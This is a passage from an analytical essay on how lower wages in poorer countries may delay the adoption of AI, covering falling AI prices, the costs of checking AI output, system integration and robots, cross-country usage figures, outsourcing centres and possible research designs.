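Wages in a rich country are roughly ten times those in a poor one. Firms in the poor country would therefore have a reason to switch to AI less than a year after firms in the rich one at the fastest rate in the table, and roughly 15 years after them at the slowest.

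The delays are shorter if low-paid workers also produce less per hour. If they take twice as long to do the same work, the gap in labour cost per unit of output is only fivefold. With AI costs falling 13-fold a year, the delay then shrinks from 11 months to between seven and eight.

The fall in AI prices may also slow over time. Roodman and Bye report that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up. If the rate slows steadily, the first tenfold drop takes about seven months and the second about nine. Employers in low-wage countries need a larger drop before AI is cheaper than their workers, so they would have to wait through the slower part of the decline.

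Wages could also change during the wait. In Restrepo's model, the cost of the computing that could replace a worker limits that worker's pay. If workers accept lower pay as AI gets cheaper, firms may have no reason to switch to AI on the date the formula gives.

The formula covers only adoption, and not the delay before a developer can afford to train a new model.

### Checking, set-up and robots

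The cost of having people check AI's work falls much more slowly than the price of AI, because cheaper tokens do not lower wages. Mertens and colleagues estimate that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If workers cost $20 an hour in the earlier example of a 90-minute task, redoing the 30 per cent of tasks that fail costs an average of $9 per task, compared with $4 for the AI. After two and a half years, the cost of redoing failed tasks would fall to about $4.50. If the price of AI fell 13-fold a year, the AI would by then cost less than a cent per task, so almost all the remaining cost would be human labour.

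If the people who check the AI's work earn the same as those who used to do the work, low wages reduce the cost of checking and the cost of the original labour in the same proportion. The delay formula then still applies to the price of the AI, but only once the AI saves more time than the checking takes. That depends on how reliable the models are, and firms everywhere can buy the same models, so a firm in India and one in Germany could be waiting for the same improvement, whatever they pay their workers.

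Low wages matter much more if a highly paid specialist has to check the AI's work. Suppose a specialist who costs $50 an hour needs six minutes to check an hour's worth of AI output, so the checking costs $5. Even if the AI is free, a firm would save nothing by replacing a worker who costs $5 an hour, though it would save $45 an hour by replacing one who costs $50. Cheap labour could then prevent automation until the checking becomes faster or unnecessary.

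The cost of connecting AI to a firm's other software may also fall slowly, because engineers do much of that work. TechTarget describes a drinks distributor that considered using AI to cut the time to register a new customer from two weeks to less than half a day. The project would have cost as much as employing the team that did this work for three years, so the company kept the team. If the workers had cost a third as much, the project would have cost as much as employing them for nine years.

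Robots are likely to get cheaper more slowly than language models, because they need motors, sensors, batteries and metal parts as well as software. If the cost of a robot's work fell as slowly as battery prices have, a tenfold wage gap would delay its use by more than 15 years. Better software could shorten this delay by letting a robot do more work per hour. Even so, cheap labour will probably delay the automation of cleaning, farming and construction for much longer than that of office work.

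### Do countries with higher wages use more AI?

If labour costs strongly affect adoption, firms should use AI more where wages are higher. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) allows for this by classifying tasks separately for each country and counting a task as exposed to automation only if existing technology can do a meaningful part of it at acceptable quality, reliability and cost. But exposure measures what could be automated, not how much AI people use.

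Rich countries use more AI per person. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Across countries, 1 per cent higher output per person went with about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25 per cent of working-age people in the richer countries of the global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 per cent in the global South.

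These differences are in the direction we would expect from wages, but they have other explanations. A $20 monthly subscription is a small expense for an American office worker and a large one for many people in Nigeria. Poorer countries also have less reliable internet access and fewer jobs at computers. A country's AI use would be lower if people could not afford AI or if employers found workers cheaper, and national figures do not separate these two causes.

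*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, examines countries whose main languages have little text available for training. It found that the share of people using AI was about 20 per cent lower in these countries, after adjusting for social and economic differences. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that skills, institutions and infrastructure will determine which countries benefit from cheaper AI.

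Some evidence does not fit a simple pattern in which higher wages lead to more use of AI. American wages are among the highest in the world, but Microsoft estimated that 28 per cent of working-age people in the United States used AI, compared with 64 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic found that people in countries with low use were more likely to hand Claude a whole task than to work through it with Claude, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks they did. One might expect the opposite if cheap labour mainly discouraged people from replacing workers. But these figures describe how individuals use a chatbot, which may have little to do with how many people firms employ.

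Outsourcing centres are a better comparison because their staff often work in English, have good internet access and serve customers in rich countries. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant that suggested replies helped them solve about 15 per cent more problems per hour. The firm therefore used AI to help its workers despite their low wages, but this is little evidence of whether replacing them would have saved money.

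Some Indian companies are trying to replace customer-service workers with AI. LimeChat, an Indian start-up, claims that its AI agents reduce the staff needed to handle 10,000 customer queries a month by 80 per cent, Reuters reported in October 2025. If the claim is accurate, AI was already competing with some of the lowest-paid English-speaking office workers in the world. The evidence from Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest outsourcing firm, is less clear. The company announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its workforce, but its chief executive attributed the cuts to a mismatch of skills, not to AI.

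Martin Dippenaar, who runs the software company Global Kinetic, argues that call centres will soon have to consider whether people are cheaper than AI agents (*Companies brace for the token economy’s surprise hidden bill*, IT-Online, 2026). He says a single conversation can use expensive models many times, but he expects providers to keep the price of an AI agent below the cost of a human one. This is one executive's opinion, but if he is right, providers may have to charge less where labour is cheap.

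Outsourcing also changes which wage matters for automation in rich countries. Suppose an American support agent costs $30 an hour and an Indian agent costs $8, including the cost of managing the work remotely. An AI agent that costs $10 an hour is cheaper than the American, but a firm that can move the work to India has no reason to buy it. Once the AI costs less than $8, it becomes the cheapest option for customers in both countries at about the same time. High American wages may therefore do little to speed up the automation of work that firms can easily send abroad.

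To isolate the effect of wages, researchers would need to compare offices that do the same work in the same language with the same AI tools but pay different wages. They could compare a multinational company's support centres in Manila and Manchester. They could also use a rise in the minimum wage in one place, as studies of factory robots have done.
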